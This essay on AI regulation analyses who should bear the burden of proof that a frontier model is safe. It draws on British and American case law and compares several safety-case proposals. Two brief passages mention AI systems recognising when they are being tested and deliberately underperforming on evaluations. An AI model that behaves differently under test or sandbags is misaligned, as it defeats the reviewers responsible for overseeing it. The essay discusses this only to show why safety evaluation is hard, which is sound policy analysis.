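# Burdens of proof for AI developers: who must show that a model is safe, how surely, and at which stage

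## What a burden of proof is, and how to tell which one a rule shifts

A burden of proof is a legal rule about who has to prove a disputed fact, and who loses if nobody does. It usually falls on the person who brings the claim or makes the accusation. Many proposals for regulating artificial intelligence would reverse this for the companies that build the most powerful systems. Those companies would have to prove that their models are safe, instead of critics and regulators having to prove that they are dangerous.

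The proposals mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which legislators usually identify by the amount of computation used to train them. They are meant to address catastrophic risk, the risk that a single incident causes mass death or very large damage, though the threshold differs from law to law. A developer would normally set out its proof in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

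"Developers should have to prove their models safe" has at least two legal meanings. It can mean that the developer must provide evidence, after which anyone who wants to stop the model must show what is wrong with it. Or it can mean that the developer must convince the decision-maker, so that an official who has read all the evidence and is still unsure must rule against the developer. The difference matters most when there is plenty of evidence but it does not settle whether the model is safe. A law that only requires a safety case does not specify which meaning applies, since a developer can file a safety case under either.

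### Three burdens and their names

The persuasive burden is the duty to convince the decision-maker. Whoever bears it loses if the matter stays in doubt. British lawyers usually call it the legal burden, though *Sheldrake, Regulatory Offences and Reverse Legal Burdens of Proof* (Glover, 2006) also records the names "probative" and "persuasive". Americans call it the burden of persuasion, or the risk of non-persuasion.

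This burden stays with one side throughout and takes effect only at the end. According to Legal Action Group's *The burdens and standard of proof*, a text on British tribunals, it matters only when a tribunal cannot make a finding on the evidence. It can decide a case even when one side's explanation seems likelier than the other's. In *Rhesa Shipping v Edmunds* (1985), the owners of a ship lost at sea claimed on their insurance, and each side offered an explanation of the loss. The trial judge thought the owners' explanation extremely improbable and the insurers' virtually impossible, so he found for the owners. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that he had overlooked the burden. The owners had to prove their explanation more likely than not, and the insurers had to prove nothing. A judge who believes neither explanation should hold that the party with the burden has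 failed. Someone reviewing a frontier model could easily end up in the same position, unconvinced by both the developer's safety case and the critics' account of how the model would cause a disaster.

The evidential burden is a lighter duty, to put forward enough evidence for the decision-maker to consider an issue at all. Americans call it the burden of production, or of going forward with the evidence. The standard British statement is Lord Bingham's in *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004), which *Evidential or legal burdens on the defence* (2004) reproduces: "An evidential burden is not a burden of proof." A defendant who bears it must raise an issue fit for the court to consider. Once he has, the prosecutor must disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt.

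What the Lords did with the two appeals should worry anyone who thinks the verb "prove" is enough. Both statutes made it a defence for the accused "to prove" certain facts. A driver who was drunk in charge of a car could escape conviction by proving that he was not likely to drive it while over the limit, and the Lords held that he bore the persuasive burden. A man accused of belonging to a banned organisation could escape by proving, among other things, that he had taken no part in its activities while it was banned. There the majority held that he bore only an evidential burden, since anything heavier risked convicting people who had done nothing blameworthy. So the same verb produced both burdens, depending on the context and on human rights law. (Prosecutions raise special difficulties about making the accused persuade, and they come up again with enforcement.)

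A tactical burden is a practical need, not a legal duty, to answer strong evidence before the other side wins on it. British lawyers sometimes call it a provisional burden, and American lawyers have no settled name for it. Legal Action Group gives an example from *Pant*, an asylum case in which the Home Secretary alleged that an apparently genuine document was false. The judge accepted that the tribunal had to weigh the evidence as a whole, but held that in practice a party who makes such an allegation has to produce something to support it.

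British writers often fold this practical need into the evidential burden, which then appears to pass back and forth during a hearing as the evidence comes in. Sir Nicolas Browne-Wilkinson, a senior English judge, thought the phrase "evidential burden" led to error every time anyone used it. Drafters can avoid the confusion by separating the duty to produce evidence from the tactical burden. A legislature can impose the duty, but it does not need to impose a tactical burden, because one arises by itself. If an outside laboratory publishes good evidence that a model gives real help in making a pathogen, for example, the developer would be wise to reply, whatever the statute provides. A proposal that only puts some pressure on developers to respond has not shifted a burden in law.

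### Owing evidence without owing persuasion

American employment law can require a defendant to justify itself without requiring it to convince anyone. The U.S. Supreme Court set out this mechanism in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981).

Burdine joined a state agency as an accounting clerk and within months won promotion to field services coordinator. When her supervisor, the project director, resigned, she applied for the post, which stayed open for months. The agency's director eventually gave it to a man from another division, and he dismissed Burdine while cutting the staff. She sued for sex discrimination. Under the Court's scheme the case goes through three steps:

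1. The claimant proves a few basic facts: that she applied for an available job, that she was qualified, and that the employer rejected her in circumstances that suggest discrimination. The law then presumes discrimination.
2. The employer must produce evidence of a lawful reason for its decision. If it produces none, the presumption stands.
3. If the employer does produce such evidence, the presumption falls away and the claimant must persuade the court that discrimination was the real reason. She can do this directly, or by showing that the employer's explanation does not deserve belief.

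At the second step, the appeals court had required the employer to prove its reasons by a preponderance of the evidence (that is, to show they were more likely than not the true ones), and also to prove that the man was better qualified. A unanimous Supreme Court rejected both requirements. The employer had to raise a genuine issue of fact, but did not have to persuade the court that its stated reasons had actually motivated its decision.

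Justice Powell gave three answers to the appeals court's worry that employers would make up reasons. First, the explanation must be clear, reasonably specific and introduced through admissible evidence, so a lawyer's argument is not enough. Second, an employer that does not back up its explanation with further evidence risks losing at the third step, which gives it an incentive to prove its reasons anyway (a tactical burden, in the terms used above). Third, the claimant can obtain the facts through the ordinary disclosure rules and from the files of the federal agency that investigates discrimination.

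Applied to AI, the scheme would require the developer to file a safety case from which a reasonable reviewer could find the model acceptably safe. The regulator would then have to show that the case was wrong. Powell's first two answers carry over fairly well. Whether the third does depends entirely on what else is in the law, because a regulator that cannot run its own tests or read the developer's internal results is much worse placed than Burdine was to show that an explanation is false.

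### What the phrase means in an American agency

Most proposals for AI would have an agency make the decision, at least at first. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general statute on how federal agencies conduct hearings, would then apply. Under its section 7(c), the "proponent of a rule or order has the burden of proof" unless another statute provides otherwise. For decades it was unclear which burden this meant.

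The U.S. Supreme Court answered this in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). Under its "true doubt" rule, the Department of Labor had been deciding benefit claims by injured dock workers and by miners with lung disease in the claimant's favor when the evidence was evenly balanced. One claimant, Andrew Ondecko, had mined coal for 31 years. Another was the widow of Michael Santoro, who had hurt his back and neck at work and died of cancer soon afterwards. In both cases, the Department's judge found the evidence equally strong on each side and awarded benefits.

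The Court struck the rule down by six votes to three. Justice O'Connor's opinion went back to an 1833 Massachusetts judgment that had tried to separate proving a fact from producing evidence about it, and to treatise writers who complained for the next century that other courts confused the two. She concluded that by 1946 lawyers ordinarily used "burden of proof" to mean the burden of persuasion. She also made a more technical argument, which is useful for reading any draft. The Court had already held that section 7(c) requires proof by a preponderance, and a standard of proof makes sense only for a burden of persuasion. The party seeking the order therefore loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. Santoro's widow had won her award under the old rule because the evidence was evenly balanced. American Equity Underwriters, an insurer, reports that her claim failed in 1996 because the evidence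 was at best in equipoise.

British usage is now similar. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 2 Key facts checklists*, a study aid for law students, reserves "burden of proof" for the persuasive burden. A bare reference to the burden of proof in a modern statute therefore probably means the burden of persuasion in both Britain and the United States. That reading is too uncertain to rely on in a rule about catastrophic risk, though. Justice Souter, dissenting, pointed to the committee reports of 1945 and 1946, which described the burden in section 7(c) as one of "coming forward" with evidence, and three of the nine justices found that convincing.

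It is also unclear who the "proponent" is. Souter quoted a committee of New York lawyers who warned in 1945 that in a licence hearing the applicant looks like the proponent if the agency grants the licence, but the agency looks like the proponent if it refuses. The majority's reading suggests that an applicant bears the burden of persuasion, but once the applicant has made a credible case, the agency may not "stand mute and arbitrarily disbelieve credible evidence". An agency that seeks an order to halt a model is much more plainly the proponent. It seems to follow that, in hearings under the Act, an American AI regulator could not decide by itself that doubtful cases go against the developer, and that Congress would have to pass a statute saying so.

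### Presumptions can move either burden

A rebuttable presumption treats one fact as proved once someone has shown another, unless the other side answers it. For example, a legislature might presume that any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation is a catastrophic risk until its developer answers. How far this shifts the burden to the developer depends on what counts as an answer.

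In *Burdine*, only the burden of producing evidence shifted to the employer. Once the employer produced it, the presumption disappeared and the claimant had to persuade the court, although the judge could still draw inferences from the evidence that had raised the presumption. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted a textbook view that the word "presumption", properly used, refers only to this kind of device. The presumption that helps injured dock workers has the same limited effect, so it survived *Greenwich Collieries*, while the Court rejected the true doubt rule because it shifted the burden of persuasion.

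Other rules shift the burden of persuasion as well. When a worker alleged that an employer had sacked him for union activity, the National Labor Relations Board first required proof that hostility to the union had played a part. The employer then had to persuade the Board that it would have sacked the worker anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court let this arrangement stand, treating the employer's burden as an affirmative defence (a separate point that the defendant must prove). A legislature can also shift this burden by writing a presumption into a statute, and the U.S. Attorney General's manual on the 1946 Act recognised that presumptions in other statutes might alter either burden.

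So a rule that a model is "presumed unsafe unless the developer rebuts the presumption" doesn't specify which burden it shifts. It would shift the evidential burden if the wording were "unless the developer produces evidence from which a reasonable reviewer could find that the model meets the limit", and the persuasive burden if the wording were "unless the developer proves that it is more likely than not that the model meets the limit".

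### Three questions for any draft

Labels are unreliable enough that it is better to ignore them and ask what would happen in particular situations. Three questions do most of the work:

1. What happens if the developer files nothing?
2. What happens if the evidence is evenly balanced?
3. Who must act before the model is stopped?

A developer that loses by staying silent bears a burden of some kind. An English judge used this test in *Kataria* (2004), a case described by Legal Action Group in which a disqualified doctor asked a tribunal to lift his disqualification. The judge concluded that the burden was on the doctor because the tribunal would have to refuse if he put in no material. The test does not identify which burden a party bears, because a party can lose through silence under either. If an AI law fines a developer for filing nothing but leaves its model on the market, the law has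 created a reporting duty, because the developer does not lose on the question of safety.

The persuasive burden, unlike the evidential one, determines who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. A rule puts that burden on the developer if the developer would lose in that situation, and on someone else if the developer would win. Drafts often don't say who would lose, and a court will then decide from background principles, such as section 7(c) in the United States or the British starting point that the burden lies on whoever wants to disturb the status quo.

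This is partly why it matters who must act. If a developer needs permission before release, the status quo is an unreleased model and the developer is asking for a change. English criminal courts have long taken a similar view of licensed activities. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Wright* (2009), the High Court quoted earlier authority that a person who needs a licence bears the persuasive burden of showing he had one. If the developer may release first and the regulator must seek a stop order, the status quo is a model already in use.

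A rule that makes the regulator act to stop a model can also undo a burden of proof that looks heavy on paper. Suppose a statute requires developers to prove safety to a regulator's satisfaction, but lets any model go ahead if the regulator has not objected within thirty days. An understaffed regulator will let most models through without deciding whether they are safe, so their developers will not have had to prove anything.

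As Legal Action Group observe, wherever a rule depends on facts, one side always bears the risk that nobody can establish them. Burdens of proof may seem out of place in AI regulation, because a regulator and a developer can exchange questions and test results for months and are not adversaries in the way that two litigants are. British judges have made much the same point about welfare benefits. Bano (2011), in *Fundamentally different from courts*, quotes Baroness Hale's view that when both sides cooperate in an investigation, it will rarely be necessary to resort to burdens of proof, and that the first thing to ask is whether each side has played its part. That seems right for the ordinary case, and it is a good reason to give an AI regulator powers to investigate. A burden of proof is still needed for the cases where investigation leaves the facts unsettled.

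### A reviewer at exactly 50%

Suppose a law sets a limit: the yearly chance that a model causes a catastrophe must be below 1 in 10,000. No developer may release a frontier model until a reviewer at the regulator has ruled on it, and the reviewer must find facts on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. She reads the safety case, commissions some tests, hears from critics, and ends up exactly 50% confident that the model meets the limit. (The 50% measures her confidence. It does not mean that the model has an even chance of causing a catastrophe.)

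If the developer must persuade, it needed to bring her above 50%, and it has failed. The model stays back.

If the regulator must persuade, the reviewer has to be more than 50% confident that the model breaches the limit. She is exactly 50% confident of that too, so the regulator has failed and the developer may release the model.

If the developer only has to file evidence, it has done enough, because a reasonable reviewer could find in its favour on that evidence. The regulator still bears the persuasive burden and has not met it, so the developer may release the model.

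| Rule | Developer files nothing | Reviewer at exactly 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Developer must persuade | Model stays back | Model stays back |
| Regulator must persuade | Developer may release, unless the regulator proves a breach from its own evidence | Developer may release |
| Developer need only file evidence | Model stays back | Developer may release |

Judged by the right-hand column, a duty to file evidence is no stricter than leaving the whole burden on the regulator, though in the middle column it looks as strict as a duty to persuade. A developer under either duty could fairly be told that it "has to prove the model safe", but only the developer that must persuade has to keep its model back.

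Under a standard of more likely than not, shifting the persuasive burden changes the result only in the artificial case where the reviewer's confidence is exactly 50%, assuming she is willing to put a number on it at all. Under a stricter standard, the shift affects more cases. If whoever bears the burden must bring her to 90% confidence, the allocation decides every case in which her confidence that the model meets the limit is between 10% and 90%.

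Some judges doubt that this way of thinking suits forecasts. In *Rehman*, a case about threats to national security, Lord Hoffmann thought the concept of a standard of proof "not particularly helpful" when the question was the extent of a future risk rather than whether some event had happened. In a later mental health case, the English Court of Appeal suggested that tribunals would find their task easier if they applied the balance of probabilities to every issue, though it accepted that this standard matters more for disputed facts than for judgments. Someone reviewing an AI model would have to decide matters of fact, such as whether the developer ran a certain test and what the result was, and also questions much closer to what Lord Hoffmann had in mind, such as whether that result puts the yearly risk below 1 in 10,000.

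## Choosing between a duty to produce evidence and a duty to persuade

People who want AI developers to carry a burden of proof usually give three reasons. Developers know more about their models than anyone else does, a mistaken release may be impossible to reverse, and whoever creates a risk ought to justify it. These reasons don't all support the same rule, though advocates tend to offer them together as if they did. Superior knowledge is mainly a reason to make developers produce evidence, while irreversibility is a reason to make them persuade. Responsibility for creating the risk isn't a reason to prefer either burden without further argument.

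### When the developer holds the information

A developer chose the training data, can run its model with the safeguards switched off, and has test results that no outsider has seen. An outsider who had to prove the model dangerous would need much of this information and access, which the developer can provide far more easily than anyone could recreate it. That is a strong reason to make the developer provide it, but not by itself a reason to rule against the developer whenever the reviewer is unsure, because the advantage that justified shifting the burden disappears once the regulator has everything the developer has.

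The best-known legal statement of this reason comes from a dispute over French nuclear tests. In 1995 New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen a 1974 case about the tests, because it feared radioactive contamination from those France was now conducting underground. In his dissent (International Court of Justice, 1995), Judge Weeramantry observed that someone who complains of irreversible environmental damage may struggle to prove it, since the party causing the damage may hold most of the information. He saw the precautionary principle as the law's answer to this "evidentiary difficulty". Under the usual form of the principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious or irreversible damage.

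*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. It relies on Weeramantry in saying that it is logical to transfer the burden of proof to developers.

The dissent probably does not support so strong a claim. In his passage on precaution, Weeramantry thought New Zealand had made out a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to call for an answer, and that the Court could then consider provisional measures until full scientific evidence refuted the claim. New Zealand would itself have accepted, as an alternative, a ruling that France must complete an environmental impact assessment before testing. So New Zealand had to produce evidence first, and doubt would have counted against France only temporarily.

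His view was also in the minority. The United Nations' summary of the case, *Request for an Examination of the Situation*, reports that the Court dismissed New Zealand's request by 12 votes to 3. The majority held that the 1974 judgment rested on France's promise to stop testing in the atmosphere, so underground tests could not reopen it.

The International Court of Justice did address the burden of proof fifteen years later, in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), a dispute over pollution from a pulp mill. Argentina argued that the precautionary approach in a river treaty reversed the burden. The Court answered that precaution might help in interpreting the treaty but did not reverse the burden. It said that whoever asserts a fact must establish it, although the other side should still cooperate by providing evidence it holds. The Court dealt with unequal information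 by expecting the better-informed party to produce evidence, without requiring that party to persuade. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge the ruling and concede that reversing the burden does not yet have enough international support.

Another weakness of the comparison with France is that France had the data about its own tests, whereas an AI developer may know little more than anyone else about whether its model is safe. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, point to evidence that AI systems can sometimes recognise when someone is testing them, which makes good behaviour in a test less informative for the developer too. Druzin and colleagues write that developers "should fully understand" the threat their products pose before marketing them. Perhaps they should, but a developer with a duty to hand over information can only hand over what it knows.

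Unequal information does support a persuasive burden when the developer can control what the reviewer sees. The developer might run several versions of a test and report only the most reassuring, or never try the modifications an attacker would. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends precautions against weak testing, such as giving testers a version of the model that answers without being tricked, and checking whether the model is deliberately underperforming. A regulator could require all of these precautions and still miss something. If the developer must persuade, a gap in the testing counts against it, and nobody has to prove that the gap was deliberate or that the missing test would have gone badly.

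A legislature could address the same problem more directly by letting the regulator inspect records and run its own tests, and by punishing developers that omit bad results. The better these powers work, the less this problem justifies adding a persuasive burden. But a new regulator with few technical staff may not be able to use these powers well.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A reviewer can err by releasing a dangerous model or by holding back a safe one. If the first error is much worse, she should hold models back in doubtful cases, however complete the evidence is.

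A simple calculation shows how much worse it has to be. Call the cost of wrongly releasing a model L, the cost of wrongly holding one back D, and the reviewer's confidence that the model is safe q. Releasing it risks a loss of L with probability 1 − q. Holding it back risks a loss of D with probability q. Release is the better choice when

(1 − q) × L < q × D, which is the same as q > L / (L + D).

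If releasing an unsafe model is as bad as withholding a safe one, the reviewer should release the model once she is more than 50% confident that it is safe. If releasing an unsafe model is nine times as bad, she needs to be more than 90% confident, and if it is 99 times as bad, more than 99%. Comparing the harms therefore determines both which side should lose when there is doubt and how much doubt is enough. A duty to produce evidence determines neither, because it has already been met by the time the reviewer has read the file.

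Irreversibility makes L large. A developer can quickly withdraw a model that it keeps on its own servers, as Raman and colleagues point out, but nobody can recall a model after the developer publishes its weights (the numbers that make it work). The argument for a persuasive burden is therefore stronger for open release than for a limited trial on the developer's servers. The trial could still do irreversible harm, because withdrawing the model would not reverse a pandemic that it had already helped someone to start.

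Requiring the regulator to prove danger is also a problem if the clearest proof would be the catastrophe itself. Druzin and colleagues quote Robert van Lierop, Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations, who made this point about climate change in 1991: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." This is an argument against waiting for conclusive proof, and it is weaker when the regulator may act on a lower standard, such as reasonable suspicion.

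For the same reason, calling a proposal "precautionary" does not establish which burden it shifts. The Rio Declaration of 1992 only bars governments from using scientific uncertainty as an excuse to delay cost-effective measures. A government could follow that rule and still have to show that danger was more likely than not. The World Charter for Nature of 1982 is much stricter. It says an activity should not proceed unless its potential adverse effects are fully understood, which puts the persuasive burden on whoever wants to go ahead, at a standard close to certainty. Druzin and colleagues also describe a weaker reading, on which precaution only allows governments to restrict something before the science is settled. World Trade Organization judges, for instance, have let governments base health measures on a respected minority of scientific opinion.

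If L includes human extinction and someone treats that loss as infinite, the required confidence rises to 100% and no model with any remaining risk can go ahead. But delay could conceivably do extreme harm too, for example if a safe model would have helped to stop a pandemic. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar whom Druzin and colleagues quote, objects that the precautionary principle threatens to paralyse, "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". This is a good objection to a principle that counts only the risks of acting. A persuasive burden can still be justified, provided that its supporters compare wrongful release with wrongful delay and can defend the claim that wrongful release is worse.

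### Whether creating a risk is enough

The argument from responsibility is that a company that exposes other people to danger for its own profit should have to justify doing so. Wasil and colleagues support it with examples from other industries. They report that American reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years, and that regulators often require positive evidence of safety even for infants' cribs.

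A duty to justify a risk is first a duty to give reasons, which a developer can meet by producing evidence. A duty to persuade needs further argument, because nearly everyone creates some risk for others, and the law usually lets them carry on until somebody shows that the risk is excessive. Motorists, for example, do not have to prove before each journey that they will drive safely.

The argument for a duty to persuade is stronger when the risk is catastrophic, because the people exposed have not agreed to the danger and mostly cannot avoid it, and because the developer could not compensate them afterwards. When a company can pay for the damage it causes, a court can make it do so without first requiring it to prove that it will cause none. That remedy fails if the damage exceeds everything the company owns or kills the people it would owe. This argument depends mostly on the size and permanence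 of the harm, though, and the developer's role in creating the risk mainly explains why the burden should fall on the developer rather than on someone else.

### How common danger is, and what evidence costs

Besides the cost of mistakes, an economic analysis of burdens includes how common dangerous models are to begin with and how much it costs to produce evidence.

Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which 990 are safe and 10 are dangerous. The evidence is clear for most of them but looks inconclusive for 203, of which 198 are safe and 5 are dangerous. The regulator holds back all 203 if developers have the burden of persuasion, and all 203 go ahead if the regulator has it. Shifting the burden to developers therefore stops 5 dangerous models but also delays 198 safe ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong release does at least about 40 times as much harm as a wrong delay. That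 is easy to believe when the release could cause a catastrophe, but not when the model would occasionally give bad tax advice.

These numbers are invented, and nobody can supply real ones for frontier models, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how common dangerous models are. Much of the disagreement about burdens is about this starting probability. Someone who thinks one frontier model in ten is dangerous will find a persuasive burden easy to justify, while someone who thinks it is one in a million may find the same burden absurd, even if they agree about how bad a catastrophe would be.

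The cost of evidence can point the other way. Imagine that a developer can prepare a safety file for one unit of money, while a regulator without the developer's access must spend five. It seems obvious that the developer should do it. But if all 1,000 developers must file, the total is 1,000 units, whereas a regulator that investigates only the 50 most suspicious models spends 250. The developer's advantage would have to be more than twenty to one before universal filing became the cheaper way to get evidence. (This leaves out the harm from dangerous models that the regulator never investigates, which could easily outweigh the saving.)

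This is a reason to impose either burden on only a few models. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a set of proposals addressed to Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, proposes doing this with thresholds for computing power. Below a "danger threshold", developers would carry on as usual. Above it, they would have to show that their work was safe, and above a higher threshold only a single international body could develop models. If only a handful of models a year fall between the two thresholds, even an expensive file for each would cost little compared with the possible harm.

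Burdens of proof also influence developers long before a reviewer sees a model. A company that expects to lose doubtful cases has a reason to build models it can explain, and to test them while they are still easy to change. It may also abandon a useful model because it cannot show that the model is safe. Counting the regulator's wrong decisions misses both effects, since the abandoned model never reaches the regulator.

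### What the AI proposals ask for

Several proposals describe burdens in very similar language, but the three questions about silence, evenly balanced evidence and who must act help tell them apart.

Miotti gives the clearest answer. A company may develop a system above the danger threshold only if "regulators are convinced that extinction risks are acceptably low", and a company that cannot demonstrate safety may not run the experiment. This is a duty to persuade, and it applies before development as well as before release. Miotti also admits that AI experts do not know how to show safety in this sense, so critics could object that the burden amounts to a ban.

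Miotti contrasts this with responsible scaling policies, under which companies voluntarily test their models for dangerous capabilities and decide when to add safeguards. In his view, these policies reverse the burden of proof that is normal in high-risk industries, because they treat a model as safe until auditors find something wrong. A voluntary policy does not allocate a legal burden, but the default he criticizes is real. A company can go ahead because testers found nothing, even if the testers had little time or poor tools.

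Wasil and colleagues want developers to make a positive case for safety, which they call affirmative safety. The procedure has three steps:

1. The regulator lists categories of risk and sets an acceptable level for each. In their illustration, the limit is 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.
2. The developer shows that its activities keep each risk below the limit. It can draw on the model's behaviour, its internal workings and how the developer trained it, and on company practices such as information security and emergency planning.
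3. The regulator reviews the evidence and decides whether the developer is managing the risks well enough.

Some of their wording, such as a duty to "present evidence", would fit an evidential burden. Elsewhere they say that a developer "must show" that a risk is below the limit, and that a lack of clear evidence of danger is not enough. Overall, the most natural reading is that they mean a duty to persuade. But they do not state how sure the regulator must be, so a reviewer who thinks there is exactly a 50% chance that the risk is below the limit would have to guess what to do.

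Raman and colleagues build on this work. They want developers to demonstrate safety through safety cases, and governments to acquire enough expertise to check the claims. They call this a shift towards "proving safety", but their most concrete advice on uncertainty doesn't settle who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a regulator will tolerate a model that raises an amateur's chance of completing some dangerous task by up to 5 percentage points. Tests put the increase at 4 points, with a margin of error from 1 to 7. Raman and colleagues mention two possible rules. The model passes if the regulator compares the average with the limit, but fails if the regulator uses the upper end of the range. When the range overlaps the limit, they advise more testing with a larger sample. This is sensible, but it doesn't say whether the developer may release the model in the meantime, or what happens if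 the larger sample is also inconclusive. Their general advice to err on the side of safety suggests that the developer should wait.

Druzin and colleagues give the strictest test. They say that if precaution is read as reversing the burden of proof, states should not authorise AI products until people fully understand the potential adverse effects, including any existential threat. A developer could persuade a regulator that a catastrophe was extremely unlikely and still fail this test, because the potential effects might not be fully understood.

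| Proposal | Developer files nothing | Evidence evenly balanced | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | No development above the danger threshold | No development | Developer |
| Wasil and colleagues | Developer has not shown safety | Probably no approval, but no standard of proof | Developer |
| Raman and colleagues | Developer has not shown safety | More testing; release in the meantime unspecified | Developer must make the case; procedure for stopping a model unspecified |
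| Druzin and colleagues | No authorisation | No authorisation | Developer |

All four require more than paperwork, though only Miotti and Druzin and colleagues say plainly that a model must be held back if its safety is in doubt. Many people who endorse the slogan may want a milder duty, under which a developer spends a certain amount of effort trying to make its model misbehave, reports what it found, and then releases the model unless someone raises a serious problem. "Burden of evidence" would be a better name for that duty, since it does not suggest that the developer has proved anything.

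### The case against making developers persuade

Industry groups objected to California's Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. Druzin and colleagues quote two of them. The Chamber of Progress complained that the bill would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats", and the California Chamber of Commerce predicted that it would discourage innovation and make it too risky to do AI business in the state. Yet the duties that Druzin and colleagues cite from the bill were to assess whether a model could cause critical harm and to take reasonable care over safeguards. Neither required a developer to persuade a regulator before release, so a duty to persuade would presumably meet stronger resistance.

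The complaint about speculation is partly a claim that the starting probability is very low. It is also a fair procedural worry, because anyone can invent a disaster, and a developer that had to disprove every invented disaster would never finish. A legislature can answer this by requiring some credible sign of danger before the developer must respond, much as Weeramantry looked for a prima facie case. In an advisory opinion that Druzin and colleagues discuss, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea similarly said that states must take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The sign of danger could be a test result for a particular model, or a general feature such as the amount of computing power used to train it. A general feature is easier to apply, but it will also cover some harmless models.

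Another objection is that the developer of a general-purpose model may be the wrong party to carry the burden. How much harm a model causes depends on who uses it and what defences they meet, and a developer cannot foresee all of that. If hospitals, software companies and police forces can block most misuse, spending money on their defences may achieve more than spending it on persuading a regulator about the model. This argument is strong where defences are good and harm arrives gradually, but weaker for biological weapons. Raman and colleagues note that physical defences against biological attacks are often slower and more expensive to build than software patches against cyberattacks, and they suggest setting a firm limit earlier for biological risks.

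A persuasive burden might also entrench the largest firms. Assembling a convincing case has a high fixed cost, and a company that has already won approval knows what its reviewers accept. An evidential burden is expensive too, but a developer can find out when it has met it, whereas one that must persuade can never be sure it has run enough experiments. Restricting the burden to models that cost a great deal to train would protect most small firms, but it would do less for a new company trying to compete at the frontier, where a lack of competition might matter most.

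Holding back a careful developer's model may make things worse if a less careful rival in another country releases a similar one first. D, the harm from wrongly holding a model back, should include this possibility, and it could be large. The harm would be smaller if the rival faced the same burden of proof, which gives governments a reason to coordinate.

### Rules that produce evidence

Much of this argument is about quantities that nobody has measured well, which suggests that governments should begin with rules that generate evidence by requiring developers to test their models, report the results and let outsiders check them. Such rules are useful even if the critics are right, because good evidence that models are safe would show that heavier regulation was unnecessary. An evidential burden fits this approach well because it produces information about every model it covers, including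 those that turn out to be harmless, which a legislature can use when deciding whether to require more.

A persuasive burden also produces evidence, but a developer that loses if the reviewer has doubts wants results that remove them, and may prefer not to run an experiment that could create new ones. Raman and colleagues worry about a version of this problem, and recommend that regulators not penalise developers whose honest testing detects a small increase in dangerous capabilities, but require more testing instead. A legislature that makes developers persuade should therefore also specify some of the tests and require developers to disclose unfavourable results.

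A government that calls for more evidence may also be choosing, without saying so, who bears the burden of persuasion. Suppose it says that it will restrict frontier models only once it has solid evidence of danger. Until then, developers may release them, and anyone who wants to stop a release has to persuade the government first. That may be the right policy if mistakes do little harm or are easy to correct, but it places the persuasive burden on the people warning of danger just as firmly as Miotti would place it on developers. If the government collects evidence for five years before deciding who should bear the burden, the people warning of danger bear it for those five years.

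## Stating what must be proved and how surely

A rule that puts the burden of persuasion on the developer can be strict or lenient, depending on two further choices. The first is the proposition to be proved, the exact statement the developer must prove. A law could require a company to prove that its model will never contribute to a disaster, or only that the company followed its own safety manual. The second is the standard of proof, which is how sure the decision-maker must be that the proposition is true.

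Drafts often confuse what must be proved with how surely it must be proved, partly because the word "reasonable" is used for both. For example, a "reasonable assurance of safety" doesn't specify how much assurance is enough or what counts as safe.

### Six things a developer might have to prove

Most proposals use one of six propositions, or something close to one. They run roughly from heaviest to lightest:

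1. No catastrophe will occur.
2. The risk of a catastrophe is below a stated number.
3. The developer took every reasonably practicable safety measure, meaning every measure except those whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk they remove.
4. The developer took reasonable care.
5. The developer's safety framework is adequate. (A framework is the document in which a developer sets out what it will test for and how it will respond to dangerous results.)
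6. The developer followed its own framework.

A developer might test its model thoroughly and install every safeguard that experts recommend, and a terrorist group might still find a way around them that nobody had foreseen and kill thousands of people. The claim that no catastrophe would occur would then be false. The claim that the yearly risk was below 1 in 10,000 could still be true, because events that unlikely sometimes happen. The developer would probably also have taken reasonable care.

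The biggest step down the list comes after the numerical limit, because the limit concerns what the model might do to other people, while everything below it concerns how the company behaved. If nobody knows how to make a model safe, a company can take every known precaution and still have a dangerous model. A numerical limit would require the company to hold that model back, but a duty to take practicable measures might allow its release, unless holding it back counts as one of the measures.

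The drafter of a numerical limit must also specify the period it covers, whether it applies to each model or to the whole industry, and how bad a catastrophe must be to count. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an argument that the probability of a catastrophe during a "deployment window" is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. A 0.1% risk in each three-month window adds up to about 0.4% over a year. Across the industry, twenty models that each carry a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 together carry a risk of about 1 in 500. The paper recommends lower limits for worse outcomes, as in aviation.

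Even a complete limit may be hard to apply. Raman and colleagues warn that risk estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may span a very broad range. They note that people often use a model's capabilities as an imperfect proxy for its risk. A rule about capabilities is easier to test, but it doesn't account for how well the developer safeguards them.

A duty to take every reasonably practicable measure can require more than a duty of reasonable care. Suppose a safeguard costs $15 million a year and would remove a yearly 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 billion loss, for an expected benefit of $10 million a year. A developer could argue that a reasonably careful company would not buy it. But $15 million is not grossly disproportionate to $10 million, so a duty to take every reasonably practicable measure would still require it. If the safeguard cost $1 billion a year, neither duty would require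 it.

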